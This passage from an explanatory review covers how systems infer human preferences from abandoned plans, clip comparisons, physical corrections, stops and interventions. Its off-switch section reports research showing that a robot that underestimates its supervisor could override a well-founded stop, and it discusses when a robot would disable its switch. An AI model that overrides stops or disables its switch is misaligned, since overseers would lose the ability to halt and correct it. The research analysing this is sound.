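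Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called recognising abandonment automatically an open problem and proposed a probabilistic solution. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2017), in *Detecting Commitment Abandonment by Monitoring Sub-Optimal Steps during Plan Execution*, consider software agents that make commitments to each other, such as delivering a parcel. Their method counts a step as wasted if it takes the agent further from its goal and isn't among the predicted next steps. It reports abandonment if the goal has become impossible, or if the share of wasted steps exceeds a threshold the observer chooses. With a threshold of 25%, four wasted steps out of 12 would be enough.

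A longer version, *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019), reports that the method detected abandonment in nearly all cases across several standard planning problems. It also acknowledges that agents may waste steps because they are indecisive, plan badly or have several goals at once. The method is useful for predicting whether the parcel will arrive. It is less suitable for inferring preferences, because it would classify the player stuck outside the red gem's door as having abandoned her goal.

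People can also keep pursuing a goal they would do better to give up. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people fill nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant losing everything in it. The amount of each kind on offer drifted over time and sometimes jumped. Participants might want to switch because the kind they were collecting had become scarce, which Holton and colleagues call "frustration", or because another had become plentiful, which they call "temptation". Temptation here comes from a real change in the offers, whereas in time-inconsistent choice the person's ranking of the options changes as one of them draws near.

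Participants kept filling the same net for longer than a near-optimal model would have, and this bias grew as the net filled up. As they made progress, the temptation of other goals and frustration with the current one both had less influence on switching, but the influence of temptation faded faster. A problem with the current goal is therefore a likelier explanation when someone abandons it near the end than near the start. Given the bias, persistence is weak evidence that the person still considers the goal the best one available. Switching from crab to fish also did not mean that a participant preferred fish, because the reward came from filling a net, whatever was in it.

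This bias also matters to designers who test their systems on simulated people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested language models on a similar net-filling task, and most differed from people in how long they persisted. The models were from an earlier generation that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the result is a reason to compare simulated users with real ones before using simulations to predict when people give up.

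## How do people judge a piece of behaviour whose ending they have not seen?

In the gem mazes, people watched part of a path and worked out what the player wanted. Systems that learn from comparisons instead work out what the viewer wants. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the system infers the person's preferences from that choice. The clips are short because long ones are tiring to compare. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of driving, where a full recording could last for hours. The pair may come from a questionnaire, or a system can build it from a log, for instance by treating the moments before a person steps in as the worse clip.

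A short clip often stops before the outcome is clear, so the system has to infer what the person's judgement is based on. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second clip, but the usual model of human judgement predicts a preference for the first.

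### Three ways to score a segment

Each of the following models scores the two segments, then applies the Boltzmann rule to the scores. The examples use β = 1, so a segment that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen.

*Partial return* is the usual score. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017.

partial return = sum of the rewards in the segment

*Formal regret* measures how far the segment falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. It uses the *value* of a situation, which is the total reward that someone acting as well as possible could still collect from there. When actions have predictable results:

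formal regret = value at the start − (sum of the rewards in the segment + value at the end)

Less regret is better, so the score is the regret with its sign reversed.

*Bootstrapped return* replaces the true value at the end with whatever the person expects, rightly or wrongly, and leaves out the start:

bootstrapped return = sum of the rewards in the segment + the person's estimate of what follows

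Here is the car example with illustrative numbers. Segment L ends with the crash imminent, and segment R is the escape. For now, the person's expectations are correct.

| | Segment L | Segment R | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 | |
| Reward in the segment | 0 | −1 | |
| Value at the end | −10 | 0 | |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 | L, 73% |
| Formal regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 | R, over 99.9% |
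| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 10 = −10 | −1 + 0 = −1 | R, over 99.9% |

L has the higher partial return because the crash falls outside the clip. The scene at the start of R looks alarming, but its value is only −1 because good driving can still limit the damage to a scrape.

The partial-return and regret models differ in the same way on retraced steps. In the corridor, where each moment has a reward of −1, any clip of four moments has a partial return of −4. The partial-return model therefore predicts no preference between four steps toward the door and two steps out followed by two steps back. Formal regret is 0 for the direct walk and 4 for the retraced one, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the direct walk 98% of the time.

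Formal regret and bootstrapped return can rank two segments differently when the segments start in different situations. Suppose one car starts in a skid that will lose at least 10 points of reward, and its driver keeps the loss to exactly 10. Another car starts on an open road, and its driver needlessly scrapes a wall, losing 1 point. Both then stop safely. The regret model ranks the first driver higher, with a regret of 0 against 1. Bootstrapped return ranks the second much higher, at −1 against −10. The regret model rewards good decisions in a bad situation, whereas bootstrapped return measures only how things went and how they are likely to go on.

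Formal regret is different from the feeling of regret. A robot that wastes four moves has a formal regret of 4, even if it feels nothing. Someone who declines a bad bet that would have won may feel regret, but her decision has a formal regret of 0.

When chance plays a part, the general definition of formal regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action, so luck does not affect the score. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision even if the ticket wins, whereas buying a winning ticket would score well under partial return.

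### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and formal regret on people who judged clips from a simple game. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Coins bring small gains and roadblocks bring small losses. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. Participants learned the rules, played some rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers recruited 143 people but kept the answers of only 50. They excluded 58 for poor understanding of the game and 35 more for preferring at least once to hit a sheep.

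Across the remaining 1,812 comparisons, the regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the observed answer a 56% chance, and partial return gave it 54%. The advantage is small, and both models leave much of what people chose unexplained. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary clips.

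A more flexible model that could weight the three parts of formal regret separately reduced the error to 0.55. In the fitted model, the value at the end counted almost as much as the rewards in the clip, but the value at the start counted only about half as much. People seem to care a lot about where a clip is heading and to make only partial allowance for a bad start. With weights like these, people would rate the driver who handled the skid perfectly below the one who scraped the wall.

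The choice of model also affected what a system could learn from the answers. In the first 1,437 comparisons, both vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before the game ended. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move would raise both partial returns equally, so a system that assumed partial return could not learn from these comparisons whether a move cost or earned money. A system that wrongly concludes moves earn money will avoid the destination and drive around indefinitely. Trained on these data alone, the systems that assumed partial return always did worse than random driving.

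Knox and colleagues then collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return model, including pairs in which one clip ended earlier. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with large amounts of the combined data, but the regret model did so more often with only about 18 to 90 comparisons.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why systems that assume partial return can work even if people judge by formal regret. Such a system assigns each step a number so that the segments' totals match people's choices. If people judge by regret, the numbers that fit are *advantages*. An action's advantage is its expected total reward minus that of the best action available, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. A segment's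 formal regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

For the woman in the corridor, the advantages are 0 for a step toward her door, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still walk to the door, because every other action has a negative reward. Knox and colleagues prove that using perfectly learned advantages as rewards preserves the best behaviour in general. It can also make learning faster, because each advantage already includes the effect of later consequences.

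Small errors can spoil this. Suppose the system learns 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0, −1 and −2. These numbers predict the same choices between equally long clips, because every step has gone up by 1.5. But a robot that adds them up as rewards gains 0.5 for each step it stands still, so it can collect more by never leaving the corridor. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will still walk straight to the door.

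Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, using simulated judgements that followed the regret model. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the result fitted the explanation above. The robot avoided finishing when the numbers around a loop had a positive total, and it finished when every loop had a negative total, even when it would have done better to carry on. Adding the uneventful moments after the end of a task to the training clips reduced these errors but did not remove them.

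They interpret the training of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 in the same way. Developers used human comparisons to learn a score for each reply, then trained the model to maximise that score one reply at a time, without counting later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a clarifying question may only help two turns later. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because raters who judge by regret already account for what the question leads to. This reading is consistent with the training method, but the argument doesn't test how raters judge replies.

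### Changing how people judge

A designer can also try to make people's judgements fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this in the delivery game. The researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret on screen, taught people to calculate one of these measures, or changed only the wording of the question. They also checked whether the teaching carried over to a new game about a spaceship.

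The percentages below show how often each rule picked the same clip as the person, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers had steered toward that rule.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Formal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
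| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's choices more often than partial return did. People who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who had learned partial return. This supports the earlier finding, but most groups had about ten people, so a few unusual participants could have shifted the figures.

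The control results show that people consider where a clip is heading, but not whether they account for where it began. Except in the first experiment, both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the value at the start cancelled out, and formal regret made the same predictions as a bootstrapped return based on correct expectations. The results therefore don't show that people judge by formal regret in particular.

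The wording of the question alone had some effect. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them toward regret, perhaps because people were already judging that way. A designer who asks about immediate outcomes but interprets the answers as judgements about the whole course of action will introduce an error that the participants did not make.

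Teaching the regret rule had no measurable effect once people switched to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return. The regret group also rated themselves as worse at the calculation. The researchers suggest training people to judge by intuition instead.

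They also ran a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, to test whether people judge only the decision or also count luck. In the control group, a rule that included luck matched 67.8% of choices and formal regret matched 65.9%. Neither rewording of the question significantly moved people toward the rule it was meant to elicit. The experiment had only ten people per group, so it does not settle how much credit people give for a lucky escape.

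### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

Suppose a woman wrongly thinks that the car in segment L, which is about to crash, will brake by itself. Her bootstrapped return is then 0 for L and −1 for R, so she chooses L 73% of the time, although she dislikes crashes as much as anyone. A system that uses the regret model and correctly represents the car as having no automatic brakes would treat her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind crashes.

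Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, designed the bootstrapped-return model to avoid this mistake. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the treasure, and the other shows it taking one step to the left edge of the grid. She prefers the second because she believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. If the grid doesn't work that way, a system using the regret model would infer that she likes something at the left edge. Their system instead learns from her choices both a reward for each step and her expectation for each place where a clip can end. It can then attribute her choice to a high expectation at the left edge, with no reward there.

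Many choices together can separate the two explanations, though a single choice can't. Her expectation affects a clip's score only through its last position, whereas rewards count at every step. If two clips end on the same square, her expectations cancel out, so any remaining preference must come from the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, if a pair of rewards and expectations fully explains someone's preferences between clips, those rewards also rank complete futures correctly. The main assumption is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it.

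They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two simulated people made different choices, but the system recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from real people. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on the choices, and faster when all the clips ended on the same square.

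The method also works if people judge by partial return, which amounts to expecting nothing further to happen. It can fail if they judge each decision by formal regret and hold mistaken beliefs, because the mistake then affects the score of every step, not only the end of the clip. In that case, none of the three models reliably recovers what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting situation, which would also fit the partial allowance for a bad start in the delivery game.

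### Judging without knowing the best course of action

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to do so when they lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that the best move was hard to find from most positions, and the regret model still predicted choices better than partial return. But a three-move clip on a small grid is a mild test of that assumption. Someone comparing two surgical robots, for example, may have no idea what the best surgeon would do next.

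Assmus and colleagues propose a model that asks less of the person. She needs only a rough idea of how the agent she is watching will carry on. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, their score is:

score = rewards before the last step + estimated total from the last step onward if the same agent carries on

The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount. This puts the model between partial return, which ignores the future, and formal regret, which assumes the best possible future.

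If an expert could still save the car in segment L with only a scrape, the value at the end of L would be −1 instead of −10, and L's formal regret would be only 1. Under the regret model, people would then choose R just 73% of the time. But someone who expects this particular driver to hit the wall would still score L at −10 and choose R almost every time.

The two models also treat hesitation differently. If a robot in the corridor stands still for two moments, its formal regret is 2, whatever kind of robot it is. But a person who thinks the robot is stuck will expect more delay and give the clip a lower score, while someone who thinks it is checking a map may expect it to set off directly and score the clip higher.

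The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't show whether people judge this way. Outside the first experiment, most of their clips were three random moves, so participants had no consistent driver whose next moves they could predict. In a better test, people would watch several drivers long enough to learn their habits, then compare clips that stop at the same point.

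## What does a correction or a stop say about preferences?

A person comparing two clips judges behaviour that is already over, but someone watching a robot arm carry coffee over her laptop can intervene by pressing the stop button or pushing the arm aside. Jeon and colleagues call both interventions *reward-rational choices*, meaning that a designer can interpret them with a choice set, a grounding and the Boltzmann rule.

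### A stop as a choice between two paths

In this model of a stop, the person either does nothing and lets the robot follow its planned path, or presses the button and makes it stand still from that moment on.

P(stop) = exp(β × reward of the halted path) ÷ [exp(β × reward of the halted path) + exp(β × reward of the planned path)]

Suppose the halted path is worth 0, the planned path is equally likely to be worth −2 or +2, and β is 1. A stop then raises the probability that the planned path is worth −2 from 0.50 to 0.88, by the same arithmetic as for the abandoned booking.

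Stops unrelated to the plan weaken this evidence, just as site failures did for the booking. If on 30% of occasions she would stop the arm whatever it was doing, perhaps because the doorbell rang, a stop raises the probability only to 0.71. The probability would be 0.77 if 30% of the stops in a log, rather than 30% of occasions, were unrelated to the plan. It is lower in the doorbell case because unrelated stops make up 46% of all stops.

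The first calculation is too confident because it uses the wrong choice set. It assumes that she compared the planned path with standing still, but she may have been deciding whether to leave a moving arm unattended. She may also have misjudged the plan. If the arm was about to swerve round the laptop but she expected it to go straight over, she rejected a path the robot was not going to take.

A stop is stronger evidence of a bad plan when the person accepts some inconvenience to prevent that plan. If the halted arm blocks her desk, so that stopping is worth −1, the same stop raises the probability of a bad plan to 0.94 (without the doorbell). The stop still doesn't show which part of the remaining path she objected to.

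### A push as a choice among pushes

A push has a direction, so it can reveal more. Here the choice set contains every push she could have given at that moment. She moves the arm at only one point, so the designer needs a rule for turning her push into a whole path. Jeon and colleagues use the path closest to the original that starts and ends in the same places and passes through the point she chose:

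deformed path = planned path + A⁻¹ × push

P(push) = exp(β × reward of its deformed path) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward of the deformed path) over every possible push

The matrix A defines what "closest" means. A useful A links each point to its neighbours, which spreads the change along the path. On a path of five evenly spaced points, for example, moving the middle one by 4 cm might move the points on either side by 2 cm and leave the ends where they were. If A treated each point separately, the arm would jump to the new position and straight back.

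Because every deformed path ends in the same place, this method treats a push as no evidence about the destination. That is reasonable if the person pushing wants the mug carried lower, but it misinterprets the push if she is dragging the arm towards a different table.

### Stopping when a correction was possible

If she can both stop and correct the arm, her decision to use one rather than the other is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice*. They apply the Boltzmann rule twice, first to the type of feedback and then to the particular act:

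P(type of feedback) = exp(β₀ × expected reward from using that type) ÷ the sum of the same term over all available types

Here β₀ is how reliably she picks the most suitable type. Suppose the arm is heading over the laptop and she has decided to step in. She may want the coffee delivered by another route, or she may not want it moved at all. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases, while the only possible correction, a detour, is worth +2 in the first and −2 in the second. With β₀ = 1 and equal starting odds, a stop raises the probability that she doesn't want the coffee moved to 0.88. If she had no way to correct the arm, a stop would not help distinguish the two cases.

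Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn from a person's choice of feedback type, which they call the meta-choice, in a simulation where the robot crossed a grid with lava. When every available correction still led through lava, a stop was stronger evidence that lava was bad. When a correction could avoid the lava, choosing it over a stop showed that reaching the goal mattered. Modelling the meta-choice improved what the robot learned, but made it worse when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random. Real users might press stop because they don't know they can correct a robot by pushing its arm, so a designer would need to check that before relying on the meta-choice.

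### Demonstration, preference or local repair

Interpreting a correction also means deciding how good the corrected path is. Suppose the arm carries a mug 30 cm above the tabletop, and the person pushes it down to 20 cm. She would prefer 10 cm, but she stops early because pushing takes effort. In the accompanying table, we assume that she minds the mug being too high as much as she minds it being too low by the same distance.

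| Reading of the push | What the robot infers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of what she wants | Her ideal is about 20 cm | It mistakes an acceptable height for the best one |
| Preference over the original plan | She prefers 20 cm to 30 cm, so her ideal is probably below 25 cm | One push leaves many possibilities open |
| Local repair | Nothing beyond this path | She has to repeat the push on the next trip |

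*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares two simulated robots that carry coffee over a laptop while a simulated person corrects their paths. One learned from the corrections and avoided the laptop by itself after four of them. The other kept each corrected path but learned nothing about the laptop, and it needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

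Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested the preference reading on 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm. One version compared the average quality of the whole corrected path with that of the plan it replaced. Another divided both paths into 30 matching moments and compared each pair. The distance between the inferred goal and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.073 for the moment-by-moment version and 0.703 for the whole-path version, though the whole-path score varied widely between runs. A baseline that treated each step of the correction as a choice among possible next steps, which is closer to the demonstration reading, also did worse than the moment-by-moment version.

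This is good evidence for reading corrections as local preferences. But the researchers used the true goals in training and evaluated goals set by the task, so the result doesn't show how well the method would recover someone's personal taste. The moment a person steps in may also add information, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies this.

### Learning from pushes during the task

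Losey and colleagues built on work that Andrea Bajcsy and others published in 2017 and 2018. Their robot describes a path by its *features*, such as the mug's height and tilt, and gives each feature a weight for how much it matters. After a push, it deforms its path and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the deformed path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets the size of the update. If α is 1 and a push raises the feature "closeness to the table" by 0.3, its weight rises by 0.3. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights, so it will also stay close to a second table where nobody has corrected it. The rule assumes that the person weighs a better path against the effort of pushing.

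In the first of two user studies, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it yielded to each push and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning robot an average of 5.10 for how well it understood them and 4.80 for collaboration, compared with 1.70 and 1.80 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode".

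The second study looked at accidental changes during corrections. Someone pushing the robot's arm down may tilt the mug by accident, and the update rule would treat the tilt as deliberate. Losey and colleagues had 12 people compare this rule with one that updates only the feature that changed most. When both height and tilt needed correcting, the one-feature rule learned the task better. When only the height was wrong, it protected the tilt from accidental updates but learned the height less accurately. Across both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, though people spent about as much time and force on corrections with either rule.

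In both studies, the researchers showed participants the path to teach the robot. The results therefore show how well people can communicate an assigned preference through pushes, which is easier to measure than how well a robot learns a person's own preference.

Some corrections make sense only as part of a series. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong place. People could push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right place squeezed or stretched the bag, and a later push on the other arm restored its shape. A robot that treats the pushes as independent may infer from the first one that the person doesn't care about the bag.

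Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate reward function, they add up the rewards of the paths after each push, giving earlier paths less weight, and subtract the effort. They then compare this score with the best possible score for the same number of pushes. With nine participants and three candidate reward functions, this method identified the right one 82% of the time. Using only the final path gave 53%, and treating pushes as independent gave 31%, which is about chance. In a simpler online task with a single robot, the final path was nearly as informative as the sequence, because people could correct almost everything.

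Even a well-aimed push can have several explanations. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup and the table's edge. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting the person rearrange the scene while the robot repeats the same motion. If the person moves only the laptop and then accepts the motion, the laptop was the problem. None of the tested models could use pushes to identify whether the laptop or a nearby cup was the problem, but one could using scene edits. The researchers generated the data themselves, so we don't yet know whether users would find such edits natural.

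Words can also narrow down what a correction is about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines language corrections with demonstrations. In the paper's user study, this method learned the intended reward over a series of corrections and kept performing well, while the alternatives got worse as they picked up irrelevant features.

### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

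Suppose the person twists the mug upright, but the robot has a feature for height and none for tilt. If the twist also lowers the mug slightly, the robot may learn that she wants it lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to prevent this by estimating β from how efficient the push was:

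estimated β = k ÷ [2λ × (effort of her push − least effort that would have changed the known features as much)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is the weight on effort. A light tap downwards would have lowered the mug as much as her twist did, so most of her effort looks wasted and the estimated β is low. If she had pushed straight down, little effort would have been wasted and the estimate would be high.

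The robot then updates less when its features are less likely to explain the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this probability on sample pushes whose purpose they knew. In their mug example, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about height and began to move erratically, but the adaptive robot largely avoided both problems.

Discounting a correction protects the robot's existing estimate but doesn't fix the tilted mug. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low for every candidate explanation, a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what she means. They also note that a robot with many features may find a plausible but false explanation for a single push. It would then need many varied corrections to discover that no explanation fits them all.

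### When is a stop worth heeding?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that doesn't know how much a proposed action is worth to a person. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let her decide. Her decision is useful because she knows more than the robot about what the action is worth to her.

In the earlier example, where the plan is equally likely to be worth −2 or +2, always acting and always stopping both yield 0 on average. Letting a perfectly reliable person decide yields 1, because she stops only the bad plans. With β = 1, the average falls to 0.76. With β = 0, it is 0, because her stops contain no information about the plan.

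The main objection is that the robot needs an accurate model of the person to know how much weight to give her stop. Suppose it is 90% sure that the plan is good. If it assumes β = 1, a stop lowers this to 55%, so it would still calculate that continuing is better. If it assumes β = 3, the same stop lowers it to 2%. A robot that underestimates her reliability could therefore override a well-founded stop. Even a high β won't help if she misunderstands the plan, because the formula assumes she knows the plan's value.

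*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will never disable the switch if the person is fully rational. If she is not, this result requires at least that the robot be uncertain about what she wants. The analysis assumes that the robot and the person know the same prior probabilities, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

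How reliably people correct a robot also depends on how competent it is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each watch a robot arm place 64 objects. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for some participants and 25% for others. People supervising the better robot corrected 9.8% of the placements that would have succeeded and missed 2.8% of the failures. For the worse robot, the figures were 2.0% and 11.3%.

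Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. A designer who estimates people's reliability while a robot is still clumsy would therefore need to estimate it again as the robot improves.

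## What can be learned from when a person steps in, and when they do not?

A woman watches a robot arm carry her coffee across a desk for eight seconds, then pushes the arm away from her laptop. The push shows what she wants changed, but the eight seconds before it may also be evidence, because she could have stepped in at any time. If people step in as soon as a robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable, then whatever the arm did during those eight seconds was at least acceptable to her.

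### Silence as weak approval

In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues turned this idea into a learning method in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume a person considers some combinations of situation and action good enough. She leaves the robot alone while it stays within them, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back when it strays outside them.

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) learns a cost for each action in each situation. Actions the person allowed should cost no more than a fixed limit, and actions just before she took over should cost more than that limit. While she is in control, her own actions should cost less than the alternatives.

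The longer account in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) describes a test on a one-tenth-scale model car. The car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, so the researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. If the driver took over after 60 steps, the first 45 counted as good enough. They compared EIL with HG-DAgger, which copies what the person does after taking over and does not use what came before.

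On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger needed less human driving than EIL to learn to avoid collisions (223 samples, compared with 311). But its final steering was 60% jerkier than EIL's. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from rescues, which involve a lot of swerving, while EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. The driver had trained to step in consistently, which suits the method. In a separate simulation, the supervisor was a neural network that scored similar scenes very differently, and both methods stopped improving early.

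When a driver doesn't step in, that is weak evidence of what she prefers, even if she is perfectly consistent. If she lets the car drive both in the middle of the lane and slightly to the left, she accepts both positions but may still prefer one.

### A threshold for stepping in

Stepping in also takes effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a household robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. The person is likelier to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. She also has to decide before she sees what the robot does, so her decision depends on what she expects. Their model combines these factors:

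P(stepping in) = average of Φ(value of her action − value she expects from the robot's action − c)

The average covers the actions she might take, each weighted by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x, so Φ(−1) is 16%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The threshold c is higher when stepping in takes more effort.

Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be as good as hers or worse by 2, and she predicts it correctly. With c = 1, she steps in 16% of the time when it is as good and 84% of the time when it is worse. If she does not step in, the probability that the action was as good as hers therefore rises from 50% to 84%. If she would have to cross the room to step in, so that c is 3, not stepping in raises that probability only to 54%, because she would probably stay put either way. But if she does cross the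 room, the probability that the action was worse rises to 99%.

The robot can't observe these values, but it can estimate them from how she acts. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. If she would brake 90% of the time and carry on 10% of the time, she values braking more than carrying on by ln(9), or about 2.2. MILE trains one neural network to predict her actions and another to represent what she expects the robot to do.

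In a test where a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the methods it was compared with barely improved. In a study with ten people, it also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions. However, the model uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that the person knows what the robot will do. If she doesn't step in because she wrongly expects the arm to steer round the jar, that shows she trusts the robot, but it is little evidence of how much she values the jar.

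### What prompts people to step in

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the moments leading up to an intervention matter. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and scored each situation by how likely the robot was to succeed from there, using a separately trained controller as the reference. By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the score had levelled off or fallen.

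Their model therefore gives a person a higher probability of stepping in when the score has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps, and a lower probability otherwise. They used it to simulate supervisors for six learning methods, and the simulations ranked the methods in the same order as tests with real people. Only four people took part in those tests, though, so the results from one or two of them could have changed the order.

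*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* looked for the features of a robot's motion that prompt corrections. The data came from 120 people who supervised an arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes, and included 3,585 corrections. The researchers described the arm's motion at each moment by seven features:

- how closely its velocity matched that of a smooth path to the correct hole
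- how closely its position matched that path
- whether it was heading straight for the hole
- whether it kept a steady direction
- how clearly its motion revealed where it was going
- how far it still had to go
- how efficient its path was, which is the usual Boltzmann measure

They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the probability that a correction would have begun by each moment. It predicted corrections better than a version that used only the Boltzmann measure, though having seven features instead of one gave it an obvious advantage. They then removed one feature at a time. Removing efficiency or straight-line heading made predictions worse for many later corrections, but no single feature was decisive. Removing the distance to the hole improved predictions for all but the latest corrections. The researchers suggest that people pay more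 attention to whether the arm is moving as they expect than to how far it has left to go.

### Inferring the goal from the timing

The same study tested whether timing can help a robot work out where a person wants the shape to go. If the arm is moving away from the blue hole, someone who wants blue has a reason to step in now, while someone who wants the hole straight ahead does not. The WHEN model scores each possible goal by how probable it makes the observed moment of correction. The WHERE model uses the position at which she grasps the arm and her first movement to predict where she will let go, and from that, the goal. The COMBINED model multiplies the two:

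P(goal) ∝ (probability of this timing, given the goal)^0.8 × (probability of this movement, given the goal)^0.2

For example, suppose the probability that she steps in at a particular moment is 0.3 if she wants blue and 0.1 if she wants green, while the probability of her first movement is 0.4 if she wants blue and 0.6 if she wants green. The timing favours blue more strongly than the movement favours green, and together they give a 69% probability that she wants blue.

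COMBINED inferred goals more accurately than either of the other models when the test excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the arm's path. It did worse than WHERE when the test included those corrections, because people who step in late usually grasp the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot had recorded where the person let go. Timing is therefore useful for guessing early what someone wants, but in this simple task it did not help the robot learn precisely which positions would work.

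Wang and Fitzgerald drew their 876 corrections from the same data but kept only those made in the first 90% of the path, so about three quarters of all the corrections seem to have come in the final tenth. They also learned from the arm's behaviour before each correction, and tested two hypotheses about how a person's opinion of the arm changes before she steps in. Under *steady decline*, her opinion falls from each moment to the next, while under *peak and drop*, it rises until some unobserved moment and then falls. The training procedure alternates between estimating when that peak occurred and updating the values.

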